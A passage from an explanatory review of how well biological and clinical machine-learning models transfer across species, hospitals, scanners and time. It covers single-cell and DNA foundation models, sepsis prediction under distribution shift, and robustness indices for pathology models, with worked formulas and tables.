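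They also compared versions of scGPT pretrained on different tissues. The version pretrained on 814,000 kidney cells was no better than a randomly initialised network on the immune data and on Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many human tissues. A version pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells did better than the random network on at least some of these data. The kidney version was pretrained on the wrong tissue and on far fewer cells, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Pretraining on more varied tissues didn't reliably help. A version pretrained on 33 million cells from across the body did slightly worse than the blood and bone marrow version, even on other tissues.

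A larger evaluation a year later, *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It set out to test eleven models on eight tasks and 29 datasets, but one model would not run properly. The batch-correction score combined how well a method mixed the batches with how well it kept real biological differences. scGPT scored higher than Harmony on 2 of 11 datasets, and higher than ResPAN, another specialised method, on 1. On average, only Harmony and ResPAN scored better than leaving the data uncorrected. Fine-tuning improved scGPT's score.

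Liu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between performance and the size of the model or of its pretraining data. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because they compared only four models for batch correction and seven for cell annotation. With four models, even if performance rose with every increase in size, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.083.

### Matching genes between species

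The genes researchers match between species are called orthologs, and they descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. If neither species has duplicated the gene since then, the match is one-to-one. If the mouse has duplicated it, one human gene has two mouse orthologs, and the user has to drop the gene or choose one copy, such as the one with higher expression.

Each added species reduces the number of genes that all of them share. Song, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking strategies for cross-species integration of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, counted the one-to-one orthologs available for a comparison of heart cells:

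| Species compared | One-to-one orthologs |
|---|---|
| Human and long-tailed macaque | 12,998 |
| The same plus mouse | 11,202 |
| The same plus African clawed frog | 6,609 |
| The same plus zebrafish | 4,267 |

Evolution may not explain the whole decline, because the analysis included only genes measured in every dataset, and the frog and zebrafish data came from a different protocol.

Matching orthologs across species drops genes that arose recently, because they have no match in distant species. Some cell types rely on these genes more than others. *The conserved genetic program of male germ cells uncovers ancient regulators* reports that sperm precursors that have finished meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, use evolutionarily younger genes than earlier precursors do. Matching orthologs should therefore remove more of the information about these late cells than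 about earlier ones.

Even when genes are matched across species, cells tend to group by species instead of by cell type. Song and colleagues call this the species effect and tested 28 ways of removing it. The choice of algorithm mattered more than how they handled duplicated genes, although keeping duplicates helped with distant species. To check whether a correction had blurred cell types together, they trained a classifier on each species' data before and after it and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was larger for species that diverged longer ago. In hippocampus data from humans, macaques and pigs, the LIGER method mixed the species successfully but also merged several kinds of neuron with some oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres.

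### Sperm development in eight mammals

The TranscriptFormer foundation models do not need matched orthologs. They represent each gene by an embedding of the protein it codes for, so genes with similar proteins get similar inputs in any species. In *A Cross-Species Generative Cell Atlas Across 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution* (2025), Pearce, Simmonds and colleagues pretrained the largest model on 112 million cells from 12 species. They reported robust classification even for species separated by more than 685 million years of evolution, and accurate transfer of annotations between species.

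One of their tests used testis cells from eight mammals: human, chimpanzee, gorilla, rhesus macaque, marmoset, mouse, opossum and platypus. They trained a classifier on the embeddings of labelled cells from one species and used it to assign cells from another to seven types. The score was the macro F1. For each type, precision is the share of cells given that label that really are that type, and recall is the share of that type's cells that get the label. F1 combines them:

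$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is 0.69 when precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.6. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, pointed out that the published scores for two multispecies versions of TranscriptFormer were consistently below 0.5 between humans and other species. They then ran the test with scTOP, a linear method with no parameters to tune.

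scTOP first ranks the genes within each cell. With $G$ genes, a gene of rank $R_j$ has the percentile $p_j = R_j/(G+1)$, and scTOP converts this to the matching value on a standard normal curve, $S_j = \Phi^{-1}(p_j)$. A gene at the 50th percentile gets 0 and one at the 84th gets about 1. The calculation uses no other cells. If one laboratory's counts are all twice as high as another's, the ranks stay the same.

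For each known cell type $\mu$, scTOP averages the source cells of that type and ranks the genes in the average, which gives a reference profile $\xi^\mu$. Related types have similar profiles, so it corrects for their overlap:

$$A_{\mu\nu} = \sum_j \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^\nu, \qquad a^\mu = \sum_\nu [A^{-1}]_{\mu\nu} \sum_j \xi_j^\nu S_j.$$

The cell gets the label with the highest $a^\mu$. Suppose early and late spermatids have profiles that overlap by 0.8, where a profile's overlap with itself is 1. A new cell has a similarity of 0.9 to the early profile and 0.8 to the late one. After the correction, its scores are 0.72 and 0.22, a much clearer difference.

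scTOP does need matched orthologs. The human data had 34,168 genes, and Souza and Mehta first reported that other species kept roughly 14,000 of them, or about 41%. In a November revision, *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026), the range is 9,000 to 15,600. The revision also replaces the published scores of the foundation models with new runs on identical data splits. scTOP averaged a macro F1 of 0.679, Geneformer 0.639 and TF-Sapiens, the human-only version of TranscriptFormer, 0.515. scTOP was the best method for six of the eight source species.

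This is good evidence that a method that needs little compute can match or beat a foundation model here, but the size of the margin is less certain. The averages include tests within a single species, which are easier. If those scored 0.95, scTOP's average between different species would be about 0.64. Souza and Mehta did not rerun the multispecies versions of TranscriptFormer, which are meant for this task. They also classified the embeddings with logistic regression but used scTOP's own projection for scTOP, so some of the gap may come from the classifier. Like scTOP, second-placed Geneformer ranks genes within each cell and, in this test, relied on orthologs. Those two steps may matter more than the size of the model.

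scTOP also has clear limits. On Tabula Sapiens, which has many closely related cell types and noisier data, it did worse than the foundation models. Adding gene selection, compression and logistic regression raised the average to 0.887, against 0.911 for TF-Sapiens, which did better on 294 of 330 combinations of tissue and cell type. In the heart data, scTOP labelled some smooth muscle cells as red blood cells or monocytes, and these were cells in which the instrument had detected unusually few genes. Ranking cannot restore genes that the instrument missed. The Tabula Sapiens test also split cells at random within each tissue, so its scores say little about a new donor or laboratory.

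### Why chimpanzee to human was harder than chimpanzee to marmoset

In the published TranscriptFormer scores, transfer worked much better among chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and marmosets than between any of them and humans. Evolutionary distance can't explain this, because chimpanzees and humans diverged about 4 to 6 million years ago, while the marmoset's line split from their shared line 35 to 40 million years ago.

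Differences between the datasets could explain this result. The cells come from *The molecular evolution of spermatogenesis across mammals* (Murat, Mbengue and colleagues, 2023), which sequenced one to three biological replicates per species. With so few animals or people per species, anything unusual about the human donors or the handling of their tissue would look exactly like a species difference. The Mouse ENCODE data had the same problem, because species and batch varied together. Murat and colleagues improved the gene annotations of every species, which makes poor read-matching a less likely cause.

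Pretraining is another possible cause. Helical's *Model Card for TranscriptFormer* lists 12 species in the largest version's training data, including humans and mice but none of the other six mammals in the test. The model may therefore place human cells in a separate region and treat the primates missing from its training data alike. A public reviewer of the preprint noted that cells in its plots seemed to group mainly by species, although this was hard to judge by eye. But the human–mouse scores were also below 0.5, so including both species in pretraining doesn't guarantee good transfer.

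scTOP's better results on the same cells don't settle the matter. They could mean that TranscriptFormer's embeddings are at fault, or that ranking removes a technical quirk of the human data. A second human testis dataset from another laboratory would help. If a classifier trained on chimpanzee cells worked well on the new human cells, the original human samples would be the likely problem. *Science* published TranscriptFormer in 2026, but its developers do not appear to have replied to Souza and Mehta as of early December.

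The average score also hides differences between cell types. *The molecular evolution of mammalian spermatogenesis*, a review from the team that produced the data, reports that gene expression has diverged faster in sperm precursors with one set of chromosomes than in those with two. Transfer is probably harder for cells with one set, so anyone relying on transfer should check the F1 score for each cell type.

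### Models that read DNA sequence

Other foundation models take DNA sequence as input. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 of them on 100 tasks, keeping each model fixed and training a simple classifier on its embeddings for every task. The results therefore show how useful the embeddings are once labels exist. They don't show how well an already trained classifier would work on a new species.

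They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for a yes-or-no task is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count correct positive and negative predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ count false ones. MCC is 0 for chance predictions and 1 for perfect ones. It is stricter than F1 when most cases are positive. Suppose 70 of 100 bacteria are resistant to a drug, and a model correctly identifies 65 of them but only 5 of the 30 susceptible ones. Its F1 is 0.81, but its MCC is 0.15.

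To isolate the effect of pretraining data, Ledneva and colleagues compared six pairs of models with similar designs and sizes. In each pair, one model was pretrained only on human DNA and the other on DNA from many species.

| Task | Change in MCC with many species | Pairs in which many species won |
|---|---|---|
| Whether DNA is open to proteins | +0.076 | 6 of 6 |
| Where cells cut and rejoin RNA (splice sites) | +0.065 | 5 of 6 |
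| Mouse enhancers, which raise gene activity | +0.041 | 5 of 6 |
| Where regulatory proteins bind | −0.003 | 3 of 6 |
| Virus sequences | −0.025 | 3 of 6 |
| Average of all 13 categories | +0.018 | 5 of 6 |

Pretraining on more species thus helped a little on average and noticeably on a few tasks, but the choice of species had a larger effect. In two matched pairs, models with general multispecies pretraining beat a model pretrained mainly on microbes by 0.084 on average, and by 0.222 on splice sites. The splice-site gap makes biological sense because bacteria rarely splice their RNA, so their genomes contain almost no such sites. Two pairs are not many, and Ledneva and colleagues caution that plant models and a model trained only on bacteria and their relatives had no matched partners, so the results for those models may reflect design as much as data.

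Scarce labels reduced performance more than the wrong species did. The average MCC over all 40 models fell from 0.488 to 0.253 when the classifiers had only ten training examples, and to 0.106 when they had one.

### Antibiotic resistance in new species of bacteria

Predicting antibiotic resistance from a bacterium's genome is a practical test of transfer, since a hospital may meet a species that the training data lacked. Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, kept whole species out of training. The first method was Kover, which learns short rules about whether particular strings of 31 DNA letters are present. Tai repeated the test with up to three different choices of held-out species and reported approximate F1 ranges, four of which were:

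| Antibiotic | Training data | New species, used for tuning | Other new species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | 0.68–0.84 | 0.02–0.87 | 0.12–0.91 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.39–0.88 | 0.07–0.89 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Gentamicin | 0.56–0.65 | 0.18–0.87 | 0.08–0.33 |
| Tetracycline | 0.51–0.74 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.25–0.35 |

The results depended heavily on which species were new. For tetracycline, the rules did very well on the species Tai had used to tune them and poorly on the rest. The rules also depend on exact strings, and changing one DNA letter changes all 31 strings that overlap it. Two species can therefore carry nearly the same resistance gene but share few of the strings a rule needs.

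Tai then used embeddings from Evo, a DNA foundation model, to predict ampicillin resistance in 3,388 genomes from 126 species. A genome yields far too many embeddings for an ordinary classifier, so they have to be summarised. Global pooling takes averages and other statistics over the whole genome, while MiniRocket counts how often short patterns occur along the sequence of embeddings. A single resistance gene can occupy less than 0.1% of a genome, so it barely changes an average but may still produce a local pattern.

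On the first set of new species, a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar genomes had an MCC of 0.753 with MiniRocket and 0.148 with global pooling. The F1 scores were much closer, at 0.982 and 0.901. On the second set, global pooling was usually better, so a user who chose a method based on the first set could easily have chosen the wrong one. With LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, global pooling reached 0.932 on the second set, compared with 0.798 for MiniRocket.

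Tai suggests that the two sets differed in how their bacteria resist ampicillin. Some carry a gene for a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys the drug, on a piece of DNA that moves between species. Others resist it through changes spread across their chromosome. MiniRocket should suit the first kind of resistance and global pooling the second.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Tai did not check which resistance genes the genomes contained. Accuracy on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one of the main examples, rose from 0% to 100% with MiniRocket, yet the thesis elsewhere describes this species' resistance as chromosomal. *P. aeruginosa* is also naturally resistant to ampicillin, as is *Acinetobacter baumannii*, where accuracy rose from 63% to 99%. A model can score close to 100% on such species by labelling every genome resistant, without detecting a resistance gene. A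 better test would use species that include both resistant and susceptible strains. Evo's pretraining data may also have included DNA from the "new" species, though not their resistance labels.

### When the same sequence has a different effect

Ampicillin resistance also shows how a gene can keep its function across species while its effect changes. Most *Escherichia coli* carry *ampC*, a chromosomal gene for a beta-lactamase enzyme that destroys the drug, but they make too little of the enzyme to resist it. In *Enterobacter*, exposure to the drug can switch on the same gene, and the bacterium survives. A model that learned from *E. coli* that *ampC* makes no difference to resistance would be wrong about *Enterobacter*.

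Gene regulation has the same problem. A short DNA pattern may be a binding site for a certain protein in both humans and mice, but binding may raise a gene's activity only when a partner protein is present. Let $m$ be 1 if the DNA has the pattern and $c$ be 1 if the cell has the partner. A simple model of the gene's activity is

$$y = a + b\,m\,c.$$

If 90% of the source cells have the partner, the pattern raises activity by $0.9b$ on average, and a model that receives only DNA will learn that value. If 10% of the target cells have the partner, the true average effect there is $0.1b$. This is concept shift, because the same DNA has a different average effect in the target cells.

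Nagai and colleagues explain that quite different regulatory sequences can also have the same effect, because evolution tends to preserve what these sequences do more than their exact letters. They add that evolution constrains protein sequences much more tightly. This may be why a beta-lactamase gene moved to a distant species stays recognisable, while a regulatory sequence with the same job may not.

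### What successful transfers share

In the transfers that worked, the feature that determines the label was present in both source and target and acted the same way in each. scTOP could label testis cells even when platypus was the source, and the seven types it had to distinguish are broad stages and cell kinds that all mammals have. Immune cells are harder to label. In Souza and Mehta's human data, 12 of the 20 lowest-scoring combinations of tissue and cell type were T cells or natural killer cells, whose subtypes differ in only a few genes.

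The method also has to separate that feature from everything else that differs. Ranking genes within a cell removes differences in total counts, and searching for local patterns keeps the rest of the genome from obscuring a resistance gene. In *Proteus mirabilis*, which mostly resists ampicillin through acquired beta-lactamases, Tai's accuracy rose from 14 of 17 genomes with global pooling to 16 of 17 with MiniRocket. In *Enterobacter hoffmannii*, where the cause of resistance is probably chromosomal, it fell from 7 of 7 to 5 of 7. The samples are small, but both changes are consistent with this explanation.

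Before transferring labels between species, a user can predict some failures by listing the marker genes for each cell type and counting how many have an ortholog in the target species. If most of a cell type's markers have no ortholog, its labels will probably be unreliable even if the average accuracy is high.

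## How accuracy changes between hospitals and scanners, and what retraining recovers

When a model moves from one hospital to another, the species and diseases stay the same, but the patients, instruments and staff habits change. Sepsis prediction is a well-studied example. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, which sells hospital record software, also sells a model that warns of sepsis. An outside evaluation published in the United States in 2021 found that this model had an AUROC of 0.63. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* that the company had quoted a far higher figure.

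The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the move itself reduced accuracy, because the patients differed and the definitions of sepsis may have differed too. Tranchellini and colleagues at ETH Zurich made a more controlled comparison by applying one definition of sepsis to three public databases, which together held 216,536 adult intensive-care stays.

| Cohort | Where | Stays | With sepsis |
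|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Many US hospitals | 123,413 | 4.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | One US hospital | 63,425 | 5.2% |
| HiRID | One Swiss hospital | 29,698 | 6.3% |

Each stay had hourly values for 48 variables, most of them laboratory tests. The models received six hours of values at a time and had to predict sepsis six hours before it began.

The researchers first compared the inputs. Measured by the size of the differences, the two US cohorts, MIMIC-IV and eICU, were the most alike. Only 7 of the 48 variables differed between them by at least half a standard deviation, compared with 18 between HiRID and MIMIC-IV and 16 between HiRID and eICU. The researchers also ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the patients' averages, variances, minimums and maximums for each variable. Between the US cohorts, 29 variables differed significantly on all four, compared with 18 between HiRID and MIMIC-IV and 19 between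 HiRID and eICU. The US cohorts are the largest, so smaller differences between them count as significant.

Then they trained three kinds of neural network on one cohort and tested them on another. The transferred models had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69, while models trained on all of the target hospital's own training data reached 0.70 to 0.77. The results for the convolutional network, which usually transferred best, were:

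| Source and target | Source model, unchanged | New model, 5% of target data | New model, 10% | New model, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.702 |

Ten percent of the HiRID training data is about 2,400 stays, of which roughly 150 involved sepsis. A network trained on only these local stays did about as well at the Swiss hospital as one trained on 100,000 American stays. AUROC differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance, because the HiRID test set had only 170 stays with sepsis, which gives a standard error of about 0.02.

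The shift only partly explains the low score on eICU. Even a model trained on all of the eICU data reached just 0.702, so sepsis is harder to predict there from these variables. Using the Swiss model instead lowered the score by 0.092, close to the 0.085 lost on MIMIC-IV. A low AUROC at a new hospital may reflect a hard task, so judging a transferred model requires comparing it with one trained on local data.

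### Five strategies for a new hospital

Tranchellini and colleagues compared five strategies, counting fine-tuning and retraining as two forms of one.

| Strategy | What the hospital does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Runs the source model unchanged | Source model |
| Fine-tuning | Updates only the model's last layers on target data | Source model, target labels |
| Retraining | Starts from the source model and updates every layer on target data | Source model, target labels |
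| Target training | Trains a new model on target data alone | Target labels |
| Domain adaptation | Trains on both datasets and penalises differences between their internal representations | Source data, target labels |
| Pooling | Mixes both datasets and trains one model | Source data, target labels |

Domain adaptation minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{source}} + L_{\text{target}} + \lambda D,$$

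where the first two terms are the prediction errors on each dataset and $D$ measures how far apart the two datasets lie inside the network. For $D$ the researchers used either maximum mean discrepancy or CORAL, which compares how pairs of internal features vary together. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the datasets together.

The best strategy depended on how many labelled stays the target hospital had. With up to 8,000 stays, retraining did best and pooling came second. With 10% of the target data or less, these two beat fine-tuning and direct use by up to 14% in AUROC. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation did best, beating retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8%, and its results varied least.

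Above 32,000 stays, the ranking depended on the measure. Across all three kinds of network, pooling had the highest AUROC, while target training had the highest area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms. For the convolutional network alone, retraining ranked first.

The evidence is weakest for large hospitals. HiRID, the smallest cohort, had fewer than 32,000 training stays, so every test with a large target used it as the source. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large source would still help a large target.

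The advantage of domain adaptation over pooling also has two possible causes, $D$ and the repetition of data. For domain adaptation, the researchers repeated the smaller dataset until it matched the size of the larger one. With 100,000 eICU stays and 12,000 Swiss stays from HiRID, the Swiss stays make up half of the training examples in domain adaptation but only 11% in plain pooling. This repetition might explain some of the gain. Pooling with the same repetition would separate the two causes, and a hospital could try it first because it is simpler.

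### Why fine-tuning did poorly

Earlier studies of sepsis models mostly used fine-tuning, but it consistently underperformed here, probably because it left the early layers unchanged. Those layers turn raw measurements into features, which the last layers combine into a risk estimate.

Suppose an early unit outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$ for a laboratory value $x$, because sick patients at the source hospital have values above 10. At the new hospital, a different analyser gives healthy patients values of about 4 and sick patients about 8. The unit now outputs 0 for everyone, so the last layers can't use its output to tell the two groups apart. Retraining the unit can move its threshold from 10 to 6.

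Tranchellini and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but retraining from the same source model did better. Many papers use "fine-tuning" to mean updating every layer, so readers have to check which layers a study changed before applying its result.

### The hospital signature in tissue images

Pathologists can scan the same slide on several machines to test the effect of the scanner alone. Sepsis researchers have no equivalent way to compare hospitals, since a patient can't go through the same illness in two of them.

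A pathology foundation model turns each image tile into an embedding. Many of these models learn without labels, for example by giving similar embeddings to two crops of one tile. The crops share a stain and a scanner, so the model can use colour and sharpness to match them. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that such training rewards models for encoding any recurring structure in the images, including technical traces. These traces do harm when hospital and diagnosis are confounded, because a classifier can then predict the diagnosis from the stain.

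de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. It identified the type of cancer with only 69% to 83% accuracy. Both ranges may be somewhat high, because each slide supplied ten tiles and the paper does not mention keeping them in the same fold.

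De Jong and colleagues also examined how the centre affects the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among the tiles with the most similar embeddings. When the classifier was wrong about breast or colon cancer, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. Each cancer had tiles from five centres, so if the centre had no effect, about one in five misleading neighbours should come from the tile's own centre. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own centre.

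The scanner seems to account for much of this signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. The three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds. Automatic clustering of the embeddings partly matched the hospitals but did not match the presence of cancer at all.

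### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to measure whether biology or the hospital has more influence on which tiles lie close together. Take one tumour tile from hospital A and find its ten nearest neighbours among the other tiles. Two invented models might give these counts:

| Neighbour | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 4 |
| Tumour, another hospital | 3 | 1 |
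| Healthy, hospital A | 2 | 4 |
| Healthy, another hospital | 1 | 1 |

The 2025 index divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital. That is 7/6, or 1.17, for model 1 and 5/8, or 0.63, for model 2. In practice, the researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile and added up all the counts before dividing. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine models scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74.

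A neighbour that matches on both class and hospital adds one to the top and one to the bottom of this fraction, which pulls the index toward 1 without saying anything about which influence is stronger. The current version therefore ignores such neighbours, along with those that match on neither. It keeps only the neighbours with the same class and another hospital (SO) and those with another class and the same hospital (OS):

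$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{SO}}{\text{SO} + \text{OS}}.$$

Model 1 gets 3/5, or 0.6, and model 2 gets 1/5, or 0.2. The new index runs from 0 to 1. For the same set of neighbours, it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the old index exceeds 1, since both mean that SO is larger than OS. The new index also leaves out tiles from the same slide.

This is the main measure in PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It has about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with Aignostics and others, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings of 20 models with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.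 *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the work, gives robustness indices of 0.463 to 0.877.

An average index can hide a very low score on one dataset. In the tests by Filiot and colleagues, Phikon-v2 averaged 0.469, but scored 0.768 on oesophageal cancer and 0.019 on Camelyon, the lymph-node data. Nearly every informative neighbour on Camelyon came from the same hospital as the tile but belonged to a different class.

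Grisi and colleagues found another weakness. On Camelyon, PathoROB's procedure leads to a neighbourhood of 11 tiles, and in most cases it contains no SO or OS neighbours at all. The index then rests on only 10% to 46% of the tiles, and on different tiles for each model. Their alternative searches outward from each tile until it has five neighbours of each kind, and compares the average distances:

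$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}.$$

If the SO neighbours (same diagnosis, other hospital) lie at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS neighbours (other diagnosis, same hospital) at 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that the OS neighbours are closer. The ranking of the models barely changed under the new measure, but it gives every tile a score. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, tied for the highest, but 13% of its tiles had a margin of zero or less. Across the 20 models, the share of such tiles ranged from 9% to 99%.

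To test whether these numbers predict errors, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. On Camelyon, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 for hospitals in the training data and 0.64 for new ones. The older index had similar correlations for hospitals in the training data. Both are therefore better at predicting how a model will handle confounded training data than how it will perform at an unfamiliar hospital.

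Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more robust. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data did best. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models on images altered in eleven realistic ways. They were more robust than older networks, but the mid-sized models did as well as the larger ones or better. Both findings could hold if the variety of the training data matters more than model size. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models were the most robust in its comparison. Its developers work partly at Aignostics, which also helped to build PathoROB, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

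### Training models to ignore the scanner and the stain

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. None of the five Camelyon hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data. The weakest models gained the most, although one of them, Phikon, still had an index of 0.24 on Camelyon.

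Forcing a model to ignore the stain could also remove useful biology, so the researchers tested the models on other tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The paper's main reported result, a 43% improvement in performance, is calculated from the models' ranks and makes these small gains look much larger.

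*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that Waiv has released two of the models but had not published its method by September 2026. The paper introduces an open method, SPECTRA. Its training data are slices of 46 human tissues, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 slides with 16,278 matching locations on each.

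In each step, SPECTRA takes a tile with one combination of scanner and stain, and 900 candidate tiles with another combination. One candidate shows the same location as the first tile, and the model has to find it. All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so only the tissue can identify the right one. Leaving out some weights for similar tissues, the loss for tile $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

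where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of tile $i$ and candidate $j$, and $\tau$ is 0.07. With just three candidates, a similarity of 0.8 for the right one and 0.7 for the other two gives a loss of 0.39. Raising the right one to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. The method trains small add-on matrices throughout the network, equivalent to less than 5% of its weights, and needs no diagnoses.

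SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and 0.366 for Phikon-v2, and most ended near 0.9. The developers used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. In a cleaner test, on scanners and stains kept out of training, the models had to find the matching tile among 256. Their success rate rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. However, the tissue locations were the same as in training, so this test shows that the method works for new scanners and stains but not that it works for new tissue.

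Simpler corrections recover less than retraining. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that performance still dropped between centres even after stain normalisation, which adjusts the image's colours, was combined with batch correction of the embeddings. Filiot and colleagues offer an explanation. In the model H-optimus-0, changing the scanner appeared to move all the embeddings in roughly the same direction, which subtraction could undo. But the original model could match tiles across scanners only in its last few layers, while the fine-tuned model reached the same level about eight layers earlier and ended higher. This fits the sepsis result, where changing only the last layers did not help much.

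Users who can't adapt a whole foundation model can still vary the training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found that foundation models were fairly robust to new stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) combined a small add-on to the model with strong artificial changes to the images, and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings.

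### Shift over time within one hospital

A model can also lose accuracy over time at the hospital where it was trained. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) divided the intensive-care patients of one Boston hospital into four periods between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on the first period to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, and tested them on later patients.

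Sepsis prediction worsened most. On patients from 2017–2019, the old model had an AUROC 0.090 lower than a model trained on patients from those years. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case in 2017–2019 than in the years it was trained on. Predictions of death and ventilator use worsened less, so a hospital can't assume that all its models lose accuracy at the same rate.

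Across the four tasks, adding data from 2011–2016 to the 2008–2010 training data raised AUROC on the latest patients by up to 0.049. On some tasks, the models trained on this larger set still had AUROCs as much as 0.071 below those of models trained on 2017–2019 data.

Guo and colleagues also tried two kinds of methods meant to prevent the decline. Some were designed to find patterns that held in every earlier period. Others used unlabelled data from between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 to align the new data with the old. Neither kind produced a more robust model than ordinary training on all the earlier data.

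This seems to conflict with the success of domain adaptation at ETH Zurich, which used two of the same methods, maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL. The main difference is that the Zurich researchers had labels for the target patients. Even a few thousand labels can correct concept shift, which aligning inputs can't do. The studies also differ in the shifts they studied and the amount of target data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. For now, a hospital should plan to keep labelling data from recent patients.

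### Losses that remain after retraining

Retraining works best when the target data contain the same information as the source data in a different form, such as a shifted laboratory scale or a bluer stain. It can't supply information that the target hospital doesn't record. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, on patients from Boston and Amsterdam.

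| Test patients | Trained on the other city | Trained on both | Trained on the same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.83 |
| Amsterdam | 0.765 | 0.844 | 0.885 |

Pooling recovered about two thirds of the lost AUROC in each city. The comparison is less exact for Boston, because the 0.83 comes from the model's original study.

Differences in what the hospitals measured probably explain part of the remaining gap. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Tan and colleagues shuffled one variable at a time and recorded how far the AUROC fell. Laboratory tests that helped at one hospital often helped less at the other, or made predictions worse. The pooled model relied more on breathing rate, heart rate and level of consciousness, which both hospitals measured regularly. It therefore transferred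 better but made less use of tests that were informative at one hospital.

A model's probabilities can also remain wrong after its ranking of patients improves. In the test data, 8.8% of the hourly labels in Boston were positive, compared with 0.55% in Amsterdam. As in the pandemic example, this label shift means that the same readings imply a much lower risk in Amsterdam. When Tan and colleagues used the Boston model in Amsterdam, its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.146, compared with 0.006 for the local model. Only 1.3% of the admissions that the Boston model flagged involved septic shock. The local model was not much better, at 2.1%, because septic shock is so rare there.

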